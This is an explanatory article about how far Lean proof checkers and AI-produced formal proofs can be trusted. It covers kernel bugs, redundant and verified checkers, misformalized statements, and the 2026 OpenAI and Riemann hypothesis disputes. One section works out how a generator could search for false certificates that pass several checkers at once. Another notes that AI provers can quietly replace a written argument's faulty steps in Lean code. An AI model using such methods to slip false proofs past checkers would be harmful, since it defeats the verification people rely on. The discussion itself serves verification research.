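Two days after the fix, Paulson used the Collatz episode to argue against storing proofs at all. People usually defend storing proofs because it allows independent checking, but Paulson knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when the main car breaks down.

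Paulson also blamed the design of these systems. He argued that the ones that store proofs tend to build inductive types and recursion into the kernel, where a mistake can make the system unsound. He prefers to assume a few axioms and derive everything else from them, which Bertrand Russell called "honest toil".

The even numbers are a small example of how this works. Suppose an operation turns a set S of whole numbers into the set containing 0 and n + 2 for every n in S. Starting from the empty set, it gives {0}, then {0, 2}, then {0, 2, 4}, and so on. The even numbers are the smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged, and ordinary set theory is enough to prove that this set exists. A proof assistant can construct recursive data types in a similar way. The code for this is long and tedious to write, but it sits outside the kernel, so a mistake in it makes the construction fail without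 causing the kernel to accept a false theorem.

De Moura, by contrast, concluded that checking with an independent kernel still worked, provided that users kept both programs up to date, because the false proof had needed a different bug in each to be accepted. He also considered it an advantage of stored proofs that a kernel can check them in a separate process from whatever produced them.

The later bugs allow a test of both positions:

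| Bug in Lean | Effect on nanoda | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameters (Collatz) | Older version accepted the proof because of a separate bug | lean4lean had the same bug |
| Record of equal terms | Rejected both known exploits | lean-inductive-models also caught them |
| Proofs treated as data | Accepted the false proof | lean4lean is believed to be unaffected |
| Overflowing reference counter | Unaffected | Any checker that avoids Lean's runtime is unaffected |

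Paulson's claim about second checkers was out of date within days. The checker nanoda caught Selsam's first six bugs, at least three of which made the official kernel unsound, and it later caught both exploits of the record of equal terms. In each case, though, the testers were looking for bugs. There is still no recorded example of nanoda exposing a false theorem that someone had seriously put forward.

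The record also weakens de Moura's argument. The bug that treated proofs as data let the same false proof past both checkers without relying on a known, unrelated bug in nanoda. This can happen when programmers copy code along with its mistakes, as lean4lean's port shows. Even programmers who write their own code may follow the same description of Lean and overlook the same case.

Paulson's advice about smaller kernels has held up better. Several of the bugs concerned inductive types, and Breitner has since taken a step toward a smaller kernel with lean-inductive-models, a tool that builds any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for the result. But a small kernel would not have prevented the counter overflow, and HOL Light's small kernel did not stop Adams's trick of renaming logical constants. For users who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends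 HOL Light or HOL4, and mentions Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, as "the ultimate".

Storage is also a problem. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, concedes that the current way of passing proofs to external kernels does not scale to the largest projects. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has 2.5 million lines, while one repository has more than 50 million and people are proposing libraries of over a billion.

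### Why two checkers can fail together

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false certificate in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both accept the same false certificate one time in a million. This estimate is reasonable when a mathematician makes an honest mistake and submits the proof once.

A generator that searches for joint failures gets many attempts. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts passes both checkers is

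1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n.

This probability is about 0.1% for a thousand attempts, 63% for a million, and 95% for three million. Lean's checkers are open source, so a generator can run them as often as its owner can afford.

The search takes far fewer attempts if the generator can get past the checkers one at a time. Finding a false certificate that passes checker A takes about 1,000 attempts on average. Suppose A's bug leaves part of that certificate unexamined, as Lean's did with phantom parameters. The generator can then change that part freely, and A will still accept the certificate. If one change in a thousand also gets it past checker B, the search needs about 1,000 more attempts, for a total of about 2,000 instead of a million. A third checker with a similar weakness would add roughly another 1,000 attempts, rather than multiplying the total by a thousand. One pair of bugs that can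 be combined this way is enough for the generator, though many pairs can't be.

Mistakes shared by both checkers raise the risk even without a search. Out of a million false certificates, each checker in this example accepts 1,000. If shared code makes both accept the same 100, they fail together on at least one in 10,000 false certificates, a hundred times the original estimate. Bugs are also repeatable, so a false certificate that passes both checkers today will pass them every time until someone fixes one of the programs.

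Extra checkers are therefore most useful when their code, programming language and authors differ, and when their developers fix bugs quickly. By December 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for testing checkers, contained 36 of them. But adding checkers can't guarantee that they will never all accept the same false proof. Guaranteeing that requires proving that at least one checker never accepts a false proof.

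### Verified kernels

In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved that the logic of Lean 3, the previous version, was consistent if a certain form of set theory was. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 added nested inductive types and a new rule for structured values to the kernel, so the 2019 proof no longer applied directly. *Lean4Lean* treats this as a cautionary tale and argues that developers need a process for preventing or correcting mistakes, since trying harder is not enough.

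lean4lean is Carneiro's attempt to provide one. It combines a checker written in Lean with a proof, still unfinished in August 2026, that the checker is correct. The proof did not yet cover inductive types, which is where the Collatz bug was. De Moura maintains that the bug was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic, and that finishing this part of the proof would have exposed it.

Breitner did not want to wait, so on 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify every step it took. The modified checker was to translate each Lean term e into a set [e]. Whenever it concluded that e had type t, it also had to prove that [e] was a member of [t]. Whenever it simplified e to e′, it had to prove that [e] = [e′]. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but constructing the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use. Breitner abandoned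 the attempt, although it produced lean-inductive-models as a by-product.

His next checker, con-leche, doesn't need such a justification for each step, because a single proof covers every run. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a translation into sets that respects the types. In the model, False corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the proof's translation would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept such a proof.

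The theorem covers all inputs, including any an attacker might construct. A missing check like the one for phantom parameters would have left a gap in the proof. This guarantee does not make the program slow. De Moura reports that con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

But con-leche is written in Lean, so it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which includes the code for large numbers. The overflowing counter and the string function show that errors there are a practical concern. kirancodes' *who watches the watchers* describes a bug in the runtime that Gopinathan had found in April while using Claude to test software with Lean proofs.

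To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. An error in Lean's runtime might cause con-leche to accept a false proof, but Rust would be very unlikely to have exactly the same error. The two checkers deliberately share an algorithm, which would normally be a weakness, but this algorithm has a proof.

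In October 2026 Lean began to include con-leche and con-ron, along with nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all four, plus a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects certain kinds of memory corruption instead of continuing and possibly giving a wrong answer. De Moura expected lean4lean's proof to be complete within months. In December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the theoretical part, but nobody had published it.

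### Why a system can't certify itself

con-leche's theorem rests on an assumption, namely that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Mathematicians usually work in a set theory called ZFC. Lean's logic is stronger, and its usual model also needs infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes so large that no one can reach them from smaller sets by the usual constructions, and ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that they exist.

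Lean's logic and this extended set theory are equiconsistent, which means that a contradiction in either would imply one in the other. Equiconsistency alone doesn't guarantee that they prove the same theorems, but Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, showed that they do for statements in second-order arithmetic, which concern whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

It would be more satisfying to prove con-leche sound in Lean without assuming anything further. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out if Lean is consistent. Call Lean's logic L. Gödel's method produces a statement G that is equivalent to "L has no proof of G". The argument then goes as follows:

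1. Suppose L proves G. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so L can also prove that this proof exists.
2. But "L has a proof of G" is the negation of G. L would therefore prove both G and its negation, and so be inconsistent. If L is consistent, it has no proof of G.
3. L can express this reasoning too, so it proves "if L is consistent, then L has no proof of G". Since G is equivalent to the last part, L proves "if L is consistent, then G".
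4. If L also proved that L is consistent, it would prove G. By step 2, it would then be inconsistent.

con-leche is meant to accept every valid Lean proof. An unconditional proof in Lean that it never accepts False would therefore show that Lean is consistent, which is what step 4 excludes. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

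Most mathematicians would consider the assumption about set theory modest, since decades of work with inaccessible cardinals have produced no contradiction. A more practical concern is that con-leche's soundness proof was checked by the official kernel, so if a kernel bug affected this proof, the theorem might not hold. Claude wrote the proof, so under Lean's guidance it would fall into the malicious category unless someone had reviewed it. Checking it with nanoda too would help, because an error would then have to get past both checkers. Checking it with con-leche would add little, since an unsound checker could accept a false proof of its own soundness.

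con-leche and con-ron also both depend on the program that exports a proof from Lean into a file, and on the processor that runs them. Using different machines makes it unlikely that a random hardware fault would affect every check, but a design flaw could still affect all processors of the same type.

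## OpenAI's 2026 mathematics releases: whether the checked statement is the intended one

Even a perfectly sound checker confirms only the statement it receives. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how easily that statement can go wrong in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In ordinary notation it reads:

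For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean compiles this statement without errors, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem concerns only positive whole numbers.

This is a *formalization error*, a formal statement that differs from the claim its author intended. This particular error would probably do little harm, because anyone trying to prove the false statement would soon notice the problem. An error that makes a statement easier to prove would not be noticed this way.

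### Statements that are true by accident

In Lean, a function must return a value for every input, even where mathematicians would call the result undefined. The library therefore fills the gaps with default values, and some familiar symbols behave unexpectedly when applied to natural numbers:

| Expression | Value in Lean |
|---|---|
| 3 − 5, with natural numbers | 0 |
| 1 / 7, with natural numbers | 0 |
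| 5 / 0 | 0 |
| √(−10), with real numbers | 0 |
| log 0 | 0 |

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a study of how to audit Lean proofs, describes an AI agent that ran into one of these conventions. The agent wrote 12^(1/7), which should be about 1.43. Lean treated 1/7 as division of natural numbers, which gives 0, so the expression became 12⁰, which is 1.

The rule for subtraction is enough to fake a proof of a famous conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately replaced the equation p + q = n with the requirement that a difference be zero, in effect p + q − n = 0. On paper the two are the same. With Lean's natural numbers, the difference is also 0 whenever p + q is smaller than n, so the primes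 3 and 3 work for every n:

| n | 3 + 3 − n, with integers | 3 + 3 − n, with natural numbers | Does 3 + 3 equal n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | no |
| 20 | −14 | 0 | no |

Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true. Karazoupis then tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, and it gave the correct sum only for 6.

A statement can also be empty because its condition can never hold. Suppose someone translates "if a third of n is 4, then n is 12" using natural numbers throughout. In natural-number division 1/3 is 0, so the condition (1/3)·n = 4 becomes 0 = 4, which no n satisfies. A claim with an impossible condition is true whatever its conclusion, so Lean would also accept a proof that n is 13.

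A formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem can be weaker, stronger, or neither. For example, the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 holds for all real numbers a and b that are at least 0. A formal version that requires both to be at least 1 is weaker because it leaves some cases unproved. A formal version that drops one of a theorem's conditions is stronger, so proving it also proves the original. If the formal version changes what the symbols mean, it is possible that neither statement implies the other.

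### Error counts in benchmarks and projects

Researchers test AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of problems stated in a formal language. A misstated problem can lower scores if it is false, since no prover can solve it, or raise them if it is easier than intended. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in miniF2F, a widely used set of olympiad-level problems, that were impossible to prove as written because of errors such as missing brackets or the wrong library function. Other problems had become too simple, and provers scored lower on the corrected versions.

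*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) audited the benchmarks miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. It found that truncated subtraction had changed the meaning of several problems in FormalMath and ProverBench. It also found statements with contradictory conditions. In *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 梦晨 (2026) cites an audit with 4,833 findings across five benchmarks, which is probably this one. There may be fewer than 4,833 broken problems, because one problem can have several faults.

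Research projects have similar errors. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten linked projects on multiplying large integers in fewer than about n·log n steps. The platform hosting them marked five as proved, but only three of these established the full claim. The other two covered only particular fixed constants. In a sixth project, which is still open, an AI agent added 21 theorems that Lean accepted but that did not help prove the target. One person did the audit, so another auditor might have judged some cases differently.

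### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems. Estimates of how many had formal proofs vary, probably because some of the code was incomplete. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. Buzzard counted around 45% with some Lean code, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported formal proofs for about a third of the results.

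By November, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that formal proofs prevent such mistakes, because more than half of the papers had no Lean code and the same error caused all three withdrawals. Another 14 papers had needed repairs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

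A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of 290 formalized results, or about 13%, does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra question from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that corollary impressive in itself and points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem. It seems to Buzzard that the company published before some of the formalizations were ready.

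Leech and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements of the remaining results matched the originals. A month later Buzzard said that many of these results still lacked systematic tests, though he had no reason to expect failures. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues were more critical in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), writing that many of the written and formal versions differ "in subtle or significant ways".

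A gap of this kind is harmless if readers know about it, as with OpenAI's December release on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that every space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere can be matched to the standard sphere by a map that is smooth in both directions. A counterexample is called an *exotic* sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but OpenAI's release note states that the Lean theorem does not cover this claim.

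A table can make such differences easy to find. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), which builds on OpenAI's formal lemmas, lists its statements beside the Lean declarations that prove them and notes where the two differ. For example, a formal definition requires each point of a graph to have at least 7 connections, while the written version requires 5. The paper explains that this doesn't matter because every point in the graphs it uses has more than 7.

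### How much code lies behind a statement

The length of a proof is a poor guide to how hard its statement is to read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the statement of the theorem fits on one. One of OpenAI's October results is a theorem that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement of this theorem takes nine lines, because Mathlib already defines the function.

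Other statements need definitions that Mathlib lacks. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state the problem. A mistake in any relevant definition could change what a later proof establishes.

The classification of finite simple groups is a larger case. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the theorem lists all the finite ones. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof in November 2026. The file stating the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Many of these lines define the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully,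 and he thought the proof's existence was by far the strongest evidence that they were right.

The proof rules out omissions from the list but not additions. If the code defined one sporadic group incorrectly, so that the real group was missing, the claim "every finite simple group is on the list" would be false, and no sound checker would accept a proof of it. An error that added surplus groups would weaken the claim but leave it true. Ruling out such additions requires a further theorem showing that every group on the list is simple.

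Large AI formalizations vary in quality. In May, Meta published a formalization of 26 textbooks. Quanta Magazine describes it as "riddled with errors", but reports that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's work. While formalizing the classification, Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) announced results including a counterexample to a conjecture of the mathematician Alain Connes. A physicist soon objected that the Lean code did not formalize the intended statement.

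The conjecture concerns groups, which are systems of reversible operations, such as rotations, that can be combined. From a group G one can build an algebra L(G), called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups can give the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens to a group that satisfies two conditions:

- *Infinite conjugacy classes* (ICC): for every element g except the identity, the expression hgh⁻¹ takes infinitely many values as h runs through the group.
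- *Property (T)*: if the group acts on a Hilbert space by length-preserving linear maps and moves some unit vectors as little as one likes, then it leaves some non-zero vector exactly where it was.

A group's algebra does not always determine the group. The binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a group under addition if one drops any carry beyond the left-hand digit. In this group 01 + 01 = 10, and it takes four copies of 01 to get back to 00. If one never carries, the same numbers form a different group, in which 01 + 01 = 00. Both groups have the same algebra, four independent copies of the complex numbers. They don't refute the conjecture because finite groups are not ICC.

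OpenAI's counterexample uses a similar difference inside much larger groups. Zhou (2026) explains in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* that one group has elements that return to the identity after exactly four steps, and the other has none. The groups are therefore different, although their algebras are the same.

The day after the announcement, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas published a paper calling the disproof invalid. According to 梦晨, Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and argued that one of the groups is not ICC and does not have property (T). The objection to ICC involves central elements, which commute with everything in the group. If g is central, hgh⁻¹ is always g, so one central element other than the identity violates ICC. Nielsen argued that the Lean lemmas about ICC concern a transformed version of the group and don't directly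 cover these elements. Nielsen also wrote two of the objections in Lean. The abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, concludes that the conjecture "remains open."

There are three possible explanations in 梦晨's report, and only one of them would save the conjecture:

- The code's group may differ from the one in OpenAI's written description. In that case the description is wrong, but the group in the code is still a counterexample.
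- The code may prove the conditions for only part of the group. A sound kernel would then reject the final theorem, since it requires them for the whole group.
- The formal definition of property (T) may be wrong. This would be a serious formalization error, because Lean would have proved a theorem about some other property.

The same applies to the definitions of ICC, of the algebras, and of when two algebras count as the same. A critic therefore needs to find a fault in one of those definitions, and can't do that by tracing the construction of the groups.

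Nielsen's own Lean files don't settle the matter either. If they proved that OpenAI's exact group fails OpenAI's exact definition of ICC, the two theorems would together prove False, which would mean a bug in Lean. Otherwise, the files use a different group or definition, and someone has to show that it matches OpenAI's. Nielsen also hadn't checked the second group. 梦晨 reports that Nielsen acknowledged this and accepted that the code's lemmas might show that group to be ICC.

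OpenAI does not seem to have answered Nielsen publicly. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* found no missing proofs or added axioms in the main files of the August release, but left human readers to judge whether the checked statement matches the conjecture. Work since then has treated the conjecture as false. Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as a counterexample and gives another, found independently with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou's example keeps the same component groups and changes only how one acts on the other. Zhou thanks several mathematicians for comments on the paper, including Cyril Houdayer. Houdayer had formulated a narrower version of the conjecture, which these examples leave open. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, treats OpenAI's disproof as settled.

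Zhou's groups would refute the conjecture even if Nielsen were right about OpenAI's groups. Zhou's proof has less formal support, though. Zhou used Lean for selected parts, and *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, lists only a conditional formalization, which assumes some ingredients. Overall, the evidence is strongly against Nielsen's conclusion.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

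OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came with a written proof and a Lean proof. Scientific American reported that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness". In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two proofs differ.

One difference concerns an estimate for reversing a derivative. The function repeats in two directions, so it is a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. Reversing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|. To keep the total finite, the estimate assumes control over more derivatives of the input than of the output. The written proof uses four more, which leaves waves of size at most about 1/(1 + |k|)³. The number of waves with |k| near r is roughly proportional to r, so the total over all waves behaves like the sum of r · 1/r³ = 1/r², which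 is finite.

The Lean proof uses five extra derivatives, which makes the waves shrink faster than necessary. The resulting estimate is weaker because it bounds the output by a quantity that may be larger. But the input has derivatives of every order, so the extra five always exist, and Lean checked that the rest of the proof works with the weaker estimate.

The other difference is in a step toward showing that two solutions of the equations are the same, where the written proof and the Lean proof use different bounds. Neither bound is simply a weaker form of the other. To prove its bound, the written proof cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses an easier case.

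These differences do not show that the theorem is unproved, as an elementary example from the same paper illustrates. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof used the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. When they asked for that argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

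An AI system usually revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the written argument, so the system can repair or replace a bad step from that argument in the code without anyone noticing.

Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, but they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Avigad and colleagues also have little doubt about the solution, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The differences still matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate, because Lean has checked only the five-derivative version.

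### Why no program can judge every translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always translate a mathematical text without changing its meaning. The difficulty is ambiguity, since what a phrase means, or whether it means anything, can depend on an unsolved problem.

Suppose a text contains the phrase "the smallest positive x in any whole-number solution of this equation". If the equation has no whole-number solution with positive x, the phrase refers to nothing, but a Lean translation might return 0. Whether the translation matches the text therefore depends on whether such a solution exists. No algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation, a result that has been known since 1970 and answered Hilbert's tenth problem. Mickus and Petkevičius note that the undecidability proof relies on this result.

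Bastounis and colleagues show that resolving ambiguities can be even harder than the halting problem, a standard undecidable question that asks whether a given program ever stops. Some questions would remain undecidable even with a hypothetical device that answered every halting question, and others would remain so with a device that answered those as well. Repeating this gives an endless hierarchy of difficulty, and resolving ambiguities can be arbitrarily high in it.

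This is a limit on methods that must work for every possible text. It doesn't prevent anyone from settling the meaning of a particular theorem, just as the halting problem doesn't prevent programmers from proving that a particular program stops. It also allows a program that approves some translations, rejects others and leaves the hard ones to people. This limit therefore gives no reason to doubt the Navier–Stokes statement, which is a single text that specialists can read.

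### Ways to test a formal statement

The most effective precaution is to state a theorem with definitions from a library that experts have reviewed. Many people have used Mathlib's zeta function, so an error in its definition would probably have caused trouble elsewhere. A reader then has to check only the few lines that state the theorem, and the comparator tool can confirm that the proof establishes that statement. People can still combine good definitions into a wrong statement, as in Buzzard's false version of Fermat's theorem, which uses only standard definitions.

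New definitions need *test lemmas*, such as the fact about π that the Flyspeck team proved to confirm its definition. For property (T), one could prove that every finite group has it and that the integers under addition do not. A definition that every group satisfied would fail the second test. For a theorem with conditions, a useful test is to exhibit one object that meets them all, which shows that the theorem isn't true merely because no such object exists. In Karazoupis's example, evaluating the claimed answer at n = 20 was enough to reveal the problem.

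AI systems can look for such tests. The AI audit prompt in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains instructions to search the statements and their definitions for subtle errors, along with suggestions to check special cases of the definitions and to prove or disprove special cases of the theorems. These tests are good at exposing errors in the cases someone thinks to try, but a definition can pass dozens of them and still be wrong for an unusual input.

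Another method is to have two people formalize a claim separately and compare the results in Lean. Proving that one statement holds exactly when the other does may not show that they mean the same thing, because any two true statements are equivalent in this sense. Once someone has proved both, the equivalence follows immediately, even if one is about primes and the other is about spheres.

Comparing the definitions is safer. For example, one could prove that a group is ICC under OpenAI's definition if and only if it is ICC under an independent one. A single group on which the definitions disagree would make this proof impossible. The proof is itself a certificate that the two definitions agree, but it would not reveal a misunderstanding shared by both people who wrote them, such as a misreading of the same textbook.

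Deriving known consequences is a good way to test whether a theorem is too weak. If every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, then every odd number from 9 upwards is the sum of three, because subtracting 3 leaves an even number to which the theorem applies. With Karazoupis's statement, this derivation gives three primes whose total may be smaller than the number, so it fails. The derivation has to use the statement being tested. A Lean proof that simply cited Harald Helfgott's result about sums of three primes, which he proved by other means, would not test the two-prime statement.

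AI judges can also compare a written statement directly with its formal version, though their mistakes vary by model. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged fully formalized were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol approved no weakened statements, but it recognized only 52.4% of the correct ones. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating the Lean code back into English doesn't avoid the problem, because someone must then check that translation too.

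## The Riemann hypothesis: checking 17 million lines that nobody had read

Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and published it on 20 November 2026. Mathlib had contained a Lean statement of the hypothesis for years, so nobody had to judge a new translation. The difficulty was the proof's size. It filled 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, and came with a four-page note instead of a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code has no comments, that a prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

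The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for complex numbers s with real part above 1. Only one holomorphic function (roughly, one that has a derivative everywhere) extends this sum to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. These zeros determine how much the number of primes up to x can differ from its expected value, and Riemann's conjecture gives the best possible limit on that difference. Alpöge's files also prove the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which play the same role for primes in progressions such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ….

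The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. They organised their case around four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November, in the same post as the false version of Fermat's theorem. He asked whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in the kernel.

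### Is the statement right?

Mathlib states the hypothesis in one line, which has five parts:

| In Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0 |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6, … |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

The clause with −2 excludes the trivial zeros. Without it the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0 and −2 does not have real part 1/2. The clause uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The 1/2 at the end of the line means one half, because the real part of s is a real number and Lean therefore uses real-number division, not the natural-number division that turned 12^(1/7) into 1.

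The clause s ≠ 1 was missing when David Loeffler first announced the formal statement. ζ has no value at 1, so Mathlib's version has a filler value there. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that they never chose this value. It results from their construction, which subtracts 1/(1 − s), and Lean evaluates that term as 0 at s = 1 because it defines 1/0 as 0. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the filler value happened to be 0, then 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and Mathlib's "Riemann hypothesis" would be false.

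Loeffler and Stoll calculated the value as (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The clause therefore makes no difference. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause reading of the release's statements, includes a Lean proof that the versions with and without the clause are equivalent.

The line also relies on Mathlib's definition of ζ. Loeffler and Stoll tested this definition by proving classical facts about it, such as Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6 and the functional equation, which relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s). Another test uses a consequence of the hypothesis. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when

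σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n for every n > 5040,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n. At n = 5040 the inequality narrowly fails, with 19,344 on the left and about 19,237 on the right. Maier reports that Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing formalization, yields Robin's inequality in Lean. If Mathlib's statement had been too weak to express the hypothesis, this derivation would almost certainly have failed. Someone who distrusts Mathlib's ζ can also read the inequality instead, since it mentions only divisors, logarithms and two constants.

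The statements about Dirichlet L-functions came from Alpöge's own files and needed a separate reading. One is that every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. This would be false if it also covered zeros with real part 0. For example, the L-function that leaves out the even numbers, L(s) = 1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + …, equals (1 − 1/2^s) · ζ(s). The factor in brackets is zero whenever 2^s = 1, which happens at every whole multiple of 2πi/log 2, and all these points have real part 0.

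### Does the code compile?

When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. The machine then ran out of memory while compiling the proof. According to Xena, Buzzard would make no claims about the proof until it compiled, so Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

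The number theorist Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 of Alpöge's files without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also reports that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files match the official copies byte for byte, which rules out a doctored library. Within a day, dozens of other people reported that the code compiled for them too.

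Successful compilation alone doesn't show that a theorem has been proved, because Lean also compiles files that use "sorry" in place of a proof or assume the theorem as an axiom.

### Does it prove that statement?

In 17 million lines, a theorem called riemannHypothesis need not be about the Riemann hypothesis. One of the files might redefine a name or a symbol, and nobody was going to read them all. The comparator tool deals with this by working from a separate statement file. Molnár (2026), in *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking*, describes the procedure, which has five steps:

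1. Someone writes a *challenge*, a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems, with a placeholder for each proof.
2. comparator exports the challenge and the *solution*, which is the code with the real proofs, as two lists of declarations.
3. It compares each theorem's name and statement in the two lists, along with the definitions on which the statement depends.
4. It lists the axioms that the solution uses and stops if any of them is not on a permitted list.
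5. It runs several checkers on the solution.

Suppose a hidden file defined RiemannHypothesis as "1 = 1". The final theorem would have the right name, and Lean would rightly accept its proof. But comparator would reject the solution because its definition would differ from the one in the challenge, which comes directly from Mathlib.

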